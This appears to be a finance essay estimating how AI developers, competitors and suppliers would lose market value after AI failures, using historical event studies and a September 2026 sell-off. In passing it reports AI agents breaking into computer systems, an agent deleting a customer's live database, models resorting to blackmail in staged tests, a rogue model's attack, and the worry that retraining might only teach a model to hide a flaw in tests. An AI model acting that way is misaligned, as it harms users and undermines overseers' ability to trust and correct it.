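Companies that harm people they do not trade with seem to lose little beyond the legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties cost. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when an allegation was first reported.

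In the cases with data on penalties, the average fine or damages award was $13.2 million and the average compliance or cleanup cost was $93.6 million. Together they averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, but the shares in those cases fell by only 0.62%. The shares probably fell by less than these costs because investors already expected some of them. Taken literally, the residual method would instead imply that pollution improved these companies' reputations. After excluding cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about 20.5% of the loss, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

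This result has held up better than many in the field. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the original analysis and applied it to more recent cases. They found no significant reputational loss in either. Penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market values. Most fines on a frontier developer worth more than a trillion dollars would also be small relative to its market value.

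Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides the victim, so comparing them is only suggestive. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, made a fairer comparison among British companies that financial regulators had punished. Between 2001 and 2011, the regulators normally revealed nothing until an investigation had ended, then announced the offence, the fine and any compensation together. Investors could therefore react to everything at once, and the researchers did not have to guess what penalty investors had expected. The researchers excluded cases with leaks, unspecified compensation or other news, which left 40.

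In 26 of the 40 cases, the companies had harmed their customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage policies. Their shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. In the other 14, the companies had harmed outsiders, for example through weak checks on money laundering, and their shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%. Fines cannot explain the gap, because they were larger relative to company value when the victims were outsiders (0.19%, against 0.13%).

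Armour and colleagues put the reputational loss at nearly nine times the fines. That is right across all 40 cases, where the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of company value and fines averaged 0.15%. But compensation averaged another 0.12%, so the loss was only about five times fines and compensation combined. In their conclusion, they wrongly apply the multiple of nine to the combined total.

The result is also less certain than its prominence suggests. The reputational loss had a t-statistic of −1.65 for the whole sample and −1.95 for harm to customers or investors, both short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A test based on ranks, which gives less weight to extreme cases, produced stronger results for both. The sample included only 14 cases of harm to outsiders, so the data are consistent with a true fall of nearly 2% in those cases. When the researchers controlled for company size, industry,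 the size of the payment and the financial crisis, the gap between the two kinds of harm shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 but remained significant.

### Which AI failures should cost a reputation

The pattern makes sense in Klein and Leffler's terms, because outsiders pay the company no premium and so have none to withdraw. It also fits Song, Deng and Wang's finding that shareholders lose more when AI is inaccurate than when it is unfair. The table applies the pattern to several kinds of AI failure.

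| Failure | Who is harmed | Likely cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's records | A customer | Lost sales, perhaps well above the direct costs |
| A developer misreports its safety tests | Customers and investors | Lost sales and dearer finance, plus a correction of an inflated price |
| A chatbot makes fake images of people who never used it | Outsiders | Little beyond fines and damages |
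| An agent breaks into a stranger's website | Outsiders | Uncertain, because customers use the same agent |

The comparison with pollution fails in the last row. A motorist learns nothing about petrol quality from a refinery leak. But a hospital that uses an AI agent does learn something when the same agent breaks into a stranger's website, because the agent might do the same inside the hospital's network or make the hospital liable for an attack on someone else. The victim's identity is therefore only a rough guide to whether customers will leave, since they leave when the news makes them expect worse service or more trouble themselves.

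Cyberattacks are an exception to the pattern in the other direction. Many expose customers' personal data, which should cause a large reputational loss, but the average loss is too small to measure reliably. Customers may think hacking happens to every company and so see little reason to prefer a competitor after an attack. If people come to see occasional AI errors the same way, those errors should cause developers little reputational loss too.

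### Tylenol and the question of blame

In September and October 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, which made Tylenol, was not to blame, but it recalled 31 million bottles on 5 October, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that the fall in Johnson & Johnson's market value far exceeded both the direct costs and the losses it shared with other makers of pain relievers. Pearsall (2002), in a later thesis on the method, wrote that at least part of the fall reflected damage to the brand.

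Tylenol had 35% of the American market for pain relievers and supplied 15% to 20% of Johnson & Johnson's profits, though only about 7% of its sales (Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982)). These figures suggest that losing Tylenol for good would have cost shareholders at most about 15% to 20% of the company's value, unless customers also abandoned its other products. A developer with one main product could lose close to 100%.

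Among later poisonings, Mitchell found significant stock-market losses only in the second Tylenol case, in 1986. Unlike the other brands, Tylenol was the leading pain reliever before both of its poisonings. This supports the idea that reputation is an asset, because a company can't lose a premium it never earned. An AI developer with a strong reputation for safety may therefore have more to lose from a safety failure than a careless competitor.

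In a 1989 study, Mitchell and Maloney found that an airline's shares fell significantly after crashes for which it was at fault, but not after others. Passengers and investors apparently distinguished a badly run airline from an unlucky one. This seems at first to contradict the Tylenol case, in which Johnson & Johnson was unlucky but still lost a great deal.

The two findings are consistent if customers care more about whether their next purchase is safe than about who was to blame. When a crash is not the airline's fault, passengers have little reason to think that its next flight is more dangerous than a competitor's. But as long as anyone could open a Tylenol bottle and close it again unnoticed, the next bottle might also be poisoned. Similarly, if a criminal tricks an AI model into harming its users, the developer may lose customers even if everyone agrees that the criminal was responsible,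 because somebody else could repeat the trick.

### How fast investors find the culprit

When several companies' products are involved in a failure, investors also have to work out whose reputation should suffer. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986. Four listed companies had supplied its main parts or services: Rockwell, Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets. Maloney and Mulherin (2003) reconstructed that day's trading and found that shares in all four fell within minutes. Sellers of Morton Thiokol so outnumbered buyers that the stock exchange halted trading in it. Its shares closed down about 12%, while the others lost about 3%.

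A presidential commission took until June to conclude that a seal in one of the boosters had failed, but investors had picked out the right company on the first day. Maloney and Mulherin could not identify who, if anyone, had traded on inside knowledge. They judged that the company's loss of about $200 million in market value was close to what the disaster eventually cost it in damages, repairs and lost business.

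Investors may not always identify the responsible company. In the Challenger case, a random guess would have had a one-in-four chance of being right, and people remember the case because investors were right. Engineers had also worried about the booster seals before the launch, so some people had good reason to suspect them. Blame for a failure involving an AI agent could be harder to assign. The developer supplied the model, but another company may have written the agent's instructions, and a third may have given it access to the damaged system. Until investors know which of them was at fault, an event study of the developer's shares will measure the loss the developer would suffer if it were responsible, multiplied by the probability investors assign to that.

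### CrowdStrike's fall and recovery

The closest precedent for a faulty AI product may be CrowdStrike's security software update of 19 July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. Mark Malek, an investment chief, described the case to Axios as "the more realistic template" for how an AI failure would hurt a portfolio.

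CrowdStrike's shares fell from about $343 to $264 in two trading days. The wider market barely moved, so almost all of the 23% fall, roughly $19 billion in market value, was abnormal. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million and sued. If CrowdStrike had paid ten claims of that size in full, the remaining $14 billion would still have been reputational loss.

The shares fell further, to about $218 in early August, when technology shares were also dropping. They regained their earlier price within about six months of the failure. By then it was clear that few customers had left. For the quarter that ended in October, CrowdStrike reported that it had kept about 97% of its existing subscription revenue.

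The residual in July was therefore a forecast, and it turned out to be too pessimistic. It may still have been reasonable, because investors had to allow for the possibility that large customers would leave, and part of the recovery came from a rising market and demand for security software. But the loss in the first days is not a reliable measure of the final cost. A researcher who measured the two days after the update would have reported a huge reputational loss, but might have reported none using the price six months later.

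### What lets a company recover

How long customers stay away matters more than how many leave. In the earlier example of a $100 share, permanently losing the customers who supplied 10% of the cash took $10 off the price. If those customers returned after three years, the price would fall by $1.06, and if they returned after one year, by only 37 cents. Even losing every customer for a year would take $3.67 off the price, provided the company could pay its bills in the meantime. A fall as steep as CrowdStrike's makes sense only if investors fear that many customers will never return, so evidence that they will can restore most of the price.

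Recovery seems easier when everyone knows what went wrong. CrowdStrike traced the crash to one faulty file and withdrew it within 78 minutes, though many computers needed repair by hand. It later said its software had expected 21 pieces of data and received 20. Customers could conclude that the rest of the product was sound. In the Tylenol case, investigators established that the capsules were poisoned after they left the factory, so the company's production was not at fault.

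It also helps if customers can check the repair. Johnson & Johnson brought Tylenol back in tamper-resistant packaging, so buyers could see whether anyone had opened a bottle. Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) reported that public confidence had returned a year after the poisonings. Buyers could easily have switched to another pain reliever, so the visible repair probably explains much of the recovery.

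CrowdStrike's customers could not easily leave. They had contracts, often for several years, and replacing the software meant reinstalling protection on thousands of machines and retraining staff. This gave the company time to improve its testing and offer customers extra products. A high renewal rate can reflect the difficulty of switching as much as restored trust, so the case may be a poor guide to companies whose customers can leave more easily.

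Some AI failures would meet these conditions. Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins on a specific cause, an open internet connection, and an outside auditor could verify that later tests ran without one. If that explanation is complete, customers have little reason to stay away.

A misaligned model would be much harder to recover from. Its developer might know what the model did without knowing which part of the training caused it. Retraining might remove the problem or only teach the model not to show it in tests, and a customer might not be able to tell which. Customers who take Anthropic's warning about its ability to measure alignment seriously might ignore a clean test result and wait for a long period of ordinary use without another incident, adding to the lost revenue each month.

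Services such as OpenRouter make it easy for software companies to switch models, so a developer cannot count on keeping them as customers after a failure. A bank that has spent a year testing one developer's agent and connecting it to its own systems would take longer to move, and might stay if the alternatives were clearly worse or seemed just as risky. Individual users and small software firms would probably leave first, so early figures on lost customers could exaggerate the eventual loss of revenue.

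The developer has one repair that customers could check more easily. It could withdraw the new model and return to an older one that customers have used for months without trouble. CrowdStrike did something similar when it withdrew its update. The developer would lose whatever the new model did better, and customers would have to believe that the flaw was new. If the older model was trained with the same methods, they might conclude that it had the same flaw but hadn't shown it yet.

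## Estimating the effect on competitors and suppliers

When customers leave an AI developer after a failure, many will switch to a competitor. But the same failure may make buyers wary of all AI, or lead governments to restrict every developer. Competitors' share prices can therefore rise or fall, which matters to anyone who holds shares in several AI companies.

### Two effects in one price

The competitive effect is a competitor's gain from winning the failing company's customers, and the contagion effect is its loss from bad news about the whole industry. As Caton, Donaldson and Goh explain in *The Intra-industry Effects of Chapter 11 Filings* (2012), competitors gain when the news reveals a weakness in one company alone, and lose when it reveals a weakness they share. Most failures have both effects, and an event study of a competitor's shares measures only their sum.

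Suppose two developers' shares are each worth $100, on the earlier assumptions of $4 of cash next year, 5% growth and a 9% required return. One developer has a failure, and enough of its customers move to the competitor to raise the competitor's cash by 5%, to $4.20 next year. That alone would lift the competitor's shares to $105. But if investors also expect new regulation to cut its growth from 5% to 4.8%, its shares are worth $4.20/(0.09 − 0.048), or $100. An event study would find no effect on the competitor, although either change alone would have moved its shares by about 5%.

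Sales figures can help separate the two effects by showing whether customers moved to competitors or stopped buying altogether, but they arrive months later. Suppliers' share prices give a faster indication. If customers only move from one developer to another, chipmakers should sell about as many chips as before, so a fall in chipmakers' shares suggests that investors expect the whole industry to shrink.

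### What happens to competitors after a bankruptcy

Much of the research on these effects concerns bankruptcies. *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) found that a portfolio of the bankrupt company's competitors lost 1% on average. The loss was larger in industries with heavy debt and in industries where competitors' shares usually moved closely with the bankrupt company's. Competitors in concentrated industries with little debt gained instead, by about 2.2% according to EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*.

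Companies whose shares usually move together probably have similar sources of cash, so trouble at one is more likely to mean trouble at the other. Debt magnifies losses because lenders have the first claim on a company's value. If a company worth $100 owes $50, a 2% fall in its value costs shareholders 4%. Competitors benefit when the market is concentrated, because customers who leave one company have few others to choose from.

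Lang and Stulz's results don't settle whether the competitive effect or contagion would be larger, because AI developers meet some of the conditions for each. High market concentration favours the competitive effect. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of companies' squared market shares. If four developers had 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales, the index would be 0.30, and US competition authorities call anything above 0.18 highly concentrated. But AI shares tend to move together, and fixed computing contracts such as Anthropic's resemble debt, both of which favour contagion.

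Caton and colleagues studied 183 US bankruptcies between 1979 and 1994. The bankrupt companies' shares lost 28.83% over three days, while those of 3,250 competitors lost an average of 0.51%. If AI competitors responded in the same proportion, their shares would fall about 0.1% when the failing developer's fell 6%, which is too small a drop for an event study to detect.

A small percentage fall in competitors' shares can be a large dollar loss if the competitors are worth much more than the company that failed. Caton and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Ferris, Jayaraman and Makhija in which competitors lost $3.32 for every dollar lost by the bankrupt companies' shareholders. The averages in Caton and colleagues' sample imply a loss of only about 29 cents, because the typical bankruptcy involved about 18 competitors that were each no larger than the bankrupt company. An AI failure could be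 more like the bankruptcies in the 1997 study. Nvidia was worth about $3.7 trillion when Anthropic listed, so a 1% fall in its shares would cost shareholders about as much as a 2.5% fall in the shares of a developer worth $1.5 trillion.

Estimates based on bankruptcies may also overstate contagion, because bankruptcies often happen in industries that are already in decline. In Caton and colleagues' sample, competitors' shares had lost about 5% more than expected over most of the year before the filing. Analysts had also cut their forecasts of competitors' profits by more in the six months before the filing than in the six months after. Some of the apparent contagion may therefore be an existing decline that would have continued without the bankruptcy.

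Not every test has found this average loss. In a student thesis, *Intra-Industry Contagion or Competitive effect in Europe*, Hurulean (2014) reports that Haensly and colleagues repeated Lang and Stulz's study in 2001 with changes meant to reduce bias and found no significant effect in either direction. Hurulean's own study of 89 European bankruptcies found that the cost of insuring competitors' debt fell slightly, as it would if competitors had gained.

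The direction of the effect may depend on the industry. Cheng and McDonald's *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements* found that airlines' shares rose when another airline went bankrupt, whereas railways' shares fell when another railway did. But when United Airlines filed for bankruptcy, shares in American, Continental and Delta dropped by 6% to 7%, according to *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (Jindal and Slotegraaf, 2023). An average of 1% is therefore a poor forecast for any one case.

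Contagion can also spread through customers and lenders. *Consumer Response to Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* found that Chrysler's 2009 bankruptcy reduced other carmakers' sales in the United States, possibly because buyers began to doubt that those companies would survive. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* found that companies paid more for loans made around the time of a competitor's bankruptcy, though the increase was smaller in concentrated industries.

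### Recalls of cars and drugs

A product recall resembles an AI reliability failure more than a bankruptcy does, because it starts with a defect. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) measured share-price losses after recalls of drugs and cars. The recalling companies lost far more market value than the direct cost of the recalls, and their competitors lost value too.

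Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, describe how Jarrell and Peltzman allowed for the fact that investors already expected some recalls. Each carmaker had two or three major recalls a year, or about one in every ten two-week periods, so Jarrell and Peltzman assumed that investors had put the chance of each recall at 10%. The price fall would then understate the full loss by a tenth, which made little difference to their results.

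The car results did not hold up well in later studies. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined them and found little evidence that recalls reduced the value of either the recalling carmakers or their competitors. Bromiley and Marcus then studied 91 major recalls by four American carmakers, all without earlier hints in The Wall Street Journal. The recalling company's shares fell, but recovered most of the loss in about a week. The losses were concentrated at Chrysler and in 1977 and 1978, when regulators enforced the rules so vigorously that carmakers recalled more cars than they built.

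Bromiley and Marcus also suggested that each unexpected recall raises investors' estimate of how many will follow. If investors raise that estimate for other carmakers too, competitors' shares will fall even though nobody has found a fault in their cars. AI incidents could have the same effect, especially while investors have few past cases to learn from.

Hoffer and colleagues' challenge did not cover the drug recalls, where the evidence of contagion is stronger. New rules may be part of the reason. After the Tylenol poisonings, US regulators required every manufacturer to use tamper-resistant packaging, so competitors that had done nothing wrong also had to pay for it. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992) found that other drug makers' shares lost value too.

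### Nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In event studies, Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) and Hill and Schneeweis (1983) found that other electric utilities' shares also fell, and that the shares of utilities relying on nuclear power fell further. Regulators required other reactors of the same design to shut down for changes and stopped licensing new plants for about a year.

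The competitive effect could hardly operate because American utilities were mostly local monopolies. A household in Pennsylvania could not respond to the accident by buying electricity from a company in Ohio. The case shows how large contagion can be when nothing offsets it, but it probably overstates the risk to AI developers, whose customers can switch.

Contagion can reach firms that use different technology. Fields and Janjigian (1989) found that American utilities' shares fell after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, although no American utility ran a reactor of that Soviet design. Investors may have feared stricter regulation or public opposition to any nuclear plant. An AI developer's shares could similarly fall after a competitor's model fails, even if the two companies train their models differently.

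Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) found significant losses among nuclear utilities in Japan, France and Germany after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, but could not confirm any in the United States. Within days, Germany suspended a recent decision to extend its reactors' lives and ordered the oldest ones to shut down. It later decided to close them all. The United States did nothing comparable. The accident had not made German reactors more dangerous than American ones, so investors were probably reacting to what they expected each government to do. French utilities also lost value although France kept its reactors running, so policy alone may not explain the pattern.

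### Volkswagen and Boeing

In September 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) compared US sales of other German cars with those of cars from elsewhere, before and after the news. It found that the scandal hurt Volkswagen's German competitors, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz, rather than helping them. Buyers valued these competitors' cars at $2,057 less on average, and the scandal reduced their annual sales by 34.6%.

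The evidence that the scandal reduced other German carmakers' sales is more convincing than the estimated size of the reduction. BMW and Mercedes-Benz together sold only about 5% fewer cars in the United States in 2016 than in 2015. If the scandal reduced their sales by 34.6%, sales would otherwise have grown by about 45%, which is hard to believe for established luxury brands in a flat market. But internet searches and Twitter comments supported the researchers' view that the scandal had hurt the reputation of German cars in general. In an earlier version of the study, Bachmann and colleagues also found lower abnormal share returns for the other German carmakers.

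The American buyers apparently grouped carmakers by country rather than by what each company had done. Investors may have grouped them by technology, since shares in Renault and Peugeot, which also sold many diesel cars, fell sharply too. After an AI failure, buyers might similarly group developers by country, by type of product or by whether they publish their models for anyone to run. Analysts who assume the wrong grouping will misjudge which companies are exposed to contagion.

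Boeing's shares fell by about 11% in the two trading days after the second fatal crash of a 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX but let aircraft from Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, keep flying, because investigators had traced the danger to the MAX's flight-control software. Over the whole year, Airbus's shares rose by more than half, while Boeing's ended roughly where they had started. This gap is consistent with a competitive effect, although a year is far too long for a reliable event study and stock markets rose strongly in 2019.

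However, Airbus could not take over most of Boeing's lost business. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 aircraft in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while Airbus's rose only from 800 to 863. Airbus's factories were already near capacity, and airlines had to wait several years for new orders. Much of Airbus's gain therefore had to come from future orders and stronger bargaining power rather than immediate sales.

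### What would decide the direction for AI

According to Ortutay, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer might cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry, public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models did no harm. The nuclear and Volkswagen cases show that this kind of contagion can happen, but the warning does not show that Anthropic considers it likely.

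The effect on competitors depends heavily on whether they use the same training methods. Helwege and Zhang (2013), in *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion*, found that financial companies' failures had no significant effect on the industry as a whole, but caused losses at competitors in the same line of business. The leading language models are very similar by that standard, because their developers first train them to predict large amounts of text and then reward them for good answers and completed tasks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from every major developer it tested sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail in staged exercises. If a failure came from that shared training, competitors would have the same problem. A wrongly configured test at one company would be much weaker evidence of problems at the others.

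Investors may not know for weeks which explanation is right. Suppose a competitor's shares would fall 20% if the flaw turned out to be shared and rise 5% if it did not. The expected change is zero when investors put the chance of a shared flaw at 20%, since 0.2 × 20% equals 0.8 × 5%. The shares fall on the first day if investors think the chance is higher than that, and rise if they think it is lower. At exactly 20%, the shares don't move until the investigation ends, when they either fall 20% or rise 5%, so a researcher who measured only the first day would miss the effect.

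The effect on competitors also depends on whether buyers can tell safe models from unsafe ones. Airlines knew which aircraft had the faulty software, but AI customers can rarely tell so clearly which models are affected, and may reduce their use of every developer's models. A narrow failure, such as an agent deleting files when given a particular instruction, would be easier to test for in competing products.

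Customers who want a different developer can often switch faster than an airline can replace its aircraft. But the new developer needs enough computing power to serve them. Ortutay notes that Anthropic listed a shortage of computing power among its risks, saying it might be unable to serve its customers adequately. A competitor in that position would have to turn some customers away or raise its prices. It could still profit from the failure, but unless it could quickly rent the capacity its rival no longer needed, it would gain less than one would expect from the rival's lost sales.

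Regulation is the most likely way for a failure to hurt competitors that were not at fault. If a regulator suspends one model, as aviation authorities did with the Boeing 737 MAX, competitors may gain. But if a government requires every developer to pass new tests before releasing a model, all of them face delays. Large developers might still prefer the tests to uncertainty, because smaller developers would find them harder to afford. A general halt to training would benefit no company that depends on releasing better models.

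### Whether a safer developer would gain

The case for a competitive effect is strongest for a developer known for safety. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, according to Ortutay. If a less careful developer's agent did serious damage, a bank hesitating between the two would have an obvious reason to choose Anthropic. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the company's brand. But the analyst also saw a failure of Anthropic's own agents as a real investment risk, which could bring legal liability, stricter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers.

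Jindal and Slotegraaf's results give this argument some support. They studied 4,923 companies that had a competitor go bankrupt between 1980 and 2017, and found that companies that spent more on research and development did better after the bankruptcy in concentrated industries but worse in industries with many competitors. Frontier developers resemble the companies that did better, since they are few and spend heavily on research. But the difference was worth only about $4.7 million to a typical company, and a single failure seldom removes or weakens a competitor the way bankruptcy does.

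A company can also lose customers because of its reputation for safety. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and courts have since disagreed about whether this was lawful. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. The loss of customers who want fewer restrictions may offset gains from those who want more safety.

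Incidents in 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence that customers move to a safer developer. Less than a week after Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Officials had presumably chosen the company before the incident, but they went ahead. That same month, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, but Replit's annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in June to about $150 million in September. Some customers may still have switched in both cases, because a company in a fast-growing market can lose some customers while gaining many more.

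The clearest complaints about a developer in this period were about quality rather than danger. In August and September 2025, technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and many programmers said online that they had moved to OpenAI's competing coding tool. OpenAI had just released a new model, so some would have tried the tool anyway. Still, the episode fits the earlier finding that shareholders lose more when AI is inaccurate than when it is unfair.

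OpenAI's revenue shortfall in December 2026 was measured against an internal target, so it doesn't show that customers left after its agents' misbehaviour. Stronger competition or an overambitious target could explain it equally well. A better test would be to compare each developer's share of requests on OpenRouter in the weeks before and after an incident, leaving out weeks with a major model release. The result would probably exaggerate switching, because OpenRouter's users can change models unusually easily.

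The argument for safer developers also depends on which company fails. If a developer with a poor safety record has an accident, buyers can blame its carelessness and switch to a competitor. If the accident happens at the developer they considered most careful, they may conclude that nobody knows how to prevent it. A serious failure at Anthropic could therefore hurt competitors more than the same failure at a company investors already distrusted.

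### Chipmakers, cloud providers and firms that build on one model

The harm to a supplier depends heavily on who else it sells to, as the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX showed. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the MAX's fuselage, earned about half its revenue from the 737 programme and announced 2,800 layoffs in January 2020, after Boeing stopped production. General Electric and the French company Safran were better protected because they jointly made engines for both the MAX and Airbus's competing aircraft. But Airbus could not increase its production enough to make up the difference, and General Electric estimated that the grounding cost it about $1.4 billion in cash in 2019.

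Chipmakers that sell to every developer resemble the engine makers. If Anthropic cut next year's $70 billion computing bill by a fifth, its suppliers would lose $14 billion of sales, but competitors that had won its customers might buy much of that capacity. Chips or data centres designed around one developer's needs are harder to resell or rent to someone else than general-purpose chips, so a supplier with a large custom order carries more of that developer's risk.

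Some suppliers, such as Broadcom, also offer developers financing or own their shares, so a developer's troubles could cause them direct losses even if demand for AI holds up. Helwege and Zhang call such losses counterparty contagion and distinguish them from losses that spread because investors learn something about similar companies. In their sample of financial failures, direct losses were usually modest and seldom caused further bankruptcies. Even most creditors of Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG had lent no more than a tenth of their own equity.

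Cloud providers, which rent computing power to developers, are harder to classify. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and owns some of its shares. A failure at Anthropic would help Google's Gemini business but hurt its cloud business and the value of its stake. These effects could offset each other, so if shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, didn't move, an analyst could not conclude that the failure was irrelevant to it. Microsoft's position is equally mixed because it owns parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic and, as Ortutay reports, is one of Anthropic's largest customers.

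A company that builds its product on a single AI model may lose market value when that model fails. In 2000 Bridgestone recalled Firestone tyres after a series of deadly accidents, many of them in Ford Explorers. *Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited* (2004) found that both Bridgestone and Ford initially lost far more market value than the direct costs of the recall, even though Ford had not made the tyres. Similarly, a hospital that buys scheduling software may blame the software company when the AI model inside it fails, even if another developer trained the model.

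Losing access to the model for a short time should do much less damage. Suppose a software company has revenue of $20 a share, costs of $16 a share that it can't avoid, and a share price of $100. Two weeks without any sales would cost it about 77 cents a share, less than 1% of its value. A company that had already tested a second model might lose only a day or two of sales. The loss becomes serious if customers leave for good, or if the company has to compensate them and can't recover the money from the developer.

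The table applies this reasoning to four possible failures. The entries are judgements about direction, since no comparable AI cases exist to measure.

| Failure | Other developers | Chipmakers | Companies built on the failed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrongly configured test at one developer | Little change or a small gain | Little change | Little change |
| A faulty agent destroys customers' records | Gain, if they have spare capacity | Little change | Loss until they switch and settle any claims |
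| A flaw in training methods that all developers share | Loss | Loss | Loss, with no obvious replacement |
| A government halt to training new models | Loss | Probably the largest loss | Smaller loss, if existing models stay on sale |

In the last row, a software company could keep selling a product based on an existing model, while a chipmaker would lose orders for chips to train the next one. Some companies outside the AI industry might gain. For example, a failure that made lawyers distrust AI tools could help the legal publishers whose shares fell when Anthropic released one. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer found a similar response after Fukushima, when renewable-energy companies' shares moved significantly in France and Germany as nuclear utilities' shares fell.

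## The September 2026 fall in AI shares after calls to slow development

No government has yet halted the training of AI models after a failure, so the effect of a halt on share prices is unknown. The closest precedent came in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that the industry should slow down for safety. AI shares fell worldwide on the next trading day, Monday 14 September. No AI system had failed that weekend, so the episode shows how investors respond to safety news rather than to a failure.

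### From a resignation to a sell-off

The warnings began on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that this time important staff still at Anthropic agreed in public. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests the alignment of Anthropic's models. The Pioneer's *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone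 at more than 10% within a decade.

Few investors seemed worried about AI causing human extinction, which barely featured among the concerns of the market professionals Axios interviewed that week. Investors had also been calm over the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. The S&P 500 closed at a record on 13 August, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026).

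On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed independent monitoring of models during their development, industry-wide regulation, and global regulation, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026). Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the call and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Elon Musk of SpaceX also agreed.

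Asian markets opened first on Monday. SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, lost 10.7% in Tokyo, according to Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) put the loss at 13%, but Sunil also reported about 10%, so Choe's figure is probably the right one for the close. Among South Korean memory-chip makers, SK Hynix fell by more than 6% and Samsung by more than 4%. In Europe, ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, lost 6%.

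Nvidia closed down 3.4% in New York according to Choe, or 3.3% according to The News International. AMD lost about 4%, and the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5%. The S&P 500 fell only 0.5% to 7,619.98, and the Nasdaq only 0.6% to 26,186.41, after being down 1.3% earlier in the day. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell.

President Trump rejected the warnings the same day. He wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and later told an AI conference that the idea of robots taking over the world was a hoax.

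### Prices a week and a month later

The Nasdaq had more than recovered its loss by Friday, although journalists remembered the week for a collapse in AI shares. The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026) reports that the index rose 0.7% over the week, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which has fewer technology companies, lost 1.7%, its worst week since March. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates that week for the first time in three years, which may have hurt the Dow more than what Amodei wrote.

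On Monday 21 September the Nasdaq closed at a record 27,122.09, 3.6% above its close a week earlier. An index of chipmakers gained 4.3% that day, and AMD rose about 10%, more than twice what it had lost on the 14th. The Straits Times reported that investors pointed to signs that spending on AI was still growing. Oil prices and Treasury yields fell the same day.

Shares fell again on 28 September. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) attributed the drop to the war between the United States and Iran and to an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model. The attack was an actual reliability failure, but its effect on prices is impossible to separate from that of the war. Any damage to the wider market was brief, as the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both closed at records six trading days later, on 6 October (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum*, 2026).

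Whether the Nasdaq had risen a month after the fall depends on the day chosen. On 14 October it was 1.9% above its 14 September close, and the S&P 500 was 1.3% above its own (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026*, 2026). Two days later the Nasdaq closed at 26,140.03, slightly below its 14 September level, after what Sterling (2026), in *The AI Builders Sank. Oil, Pills and Groceries Rallied*, described as one of the worst weeks of the year for companies that sell AI hardware.

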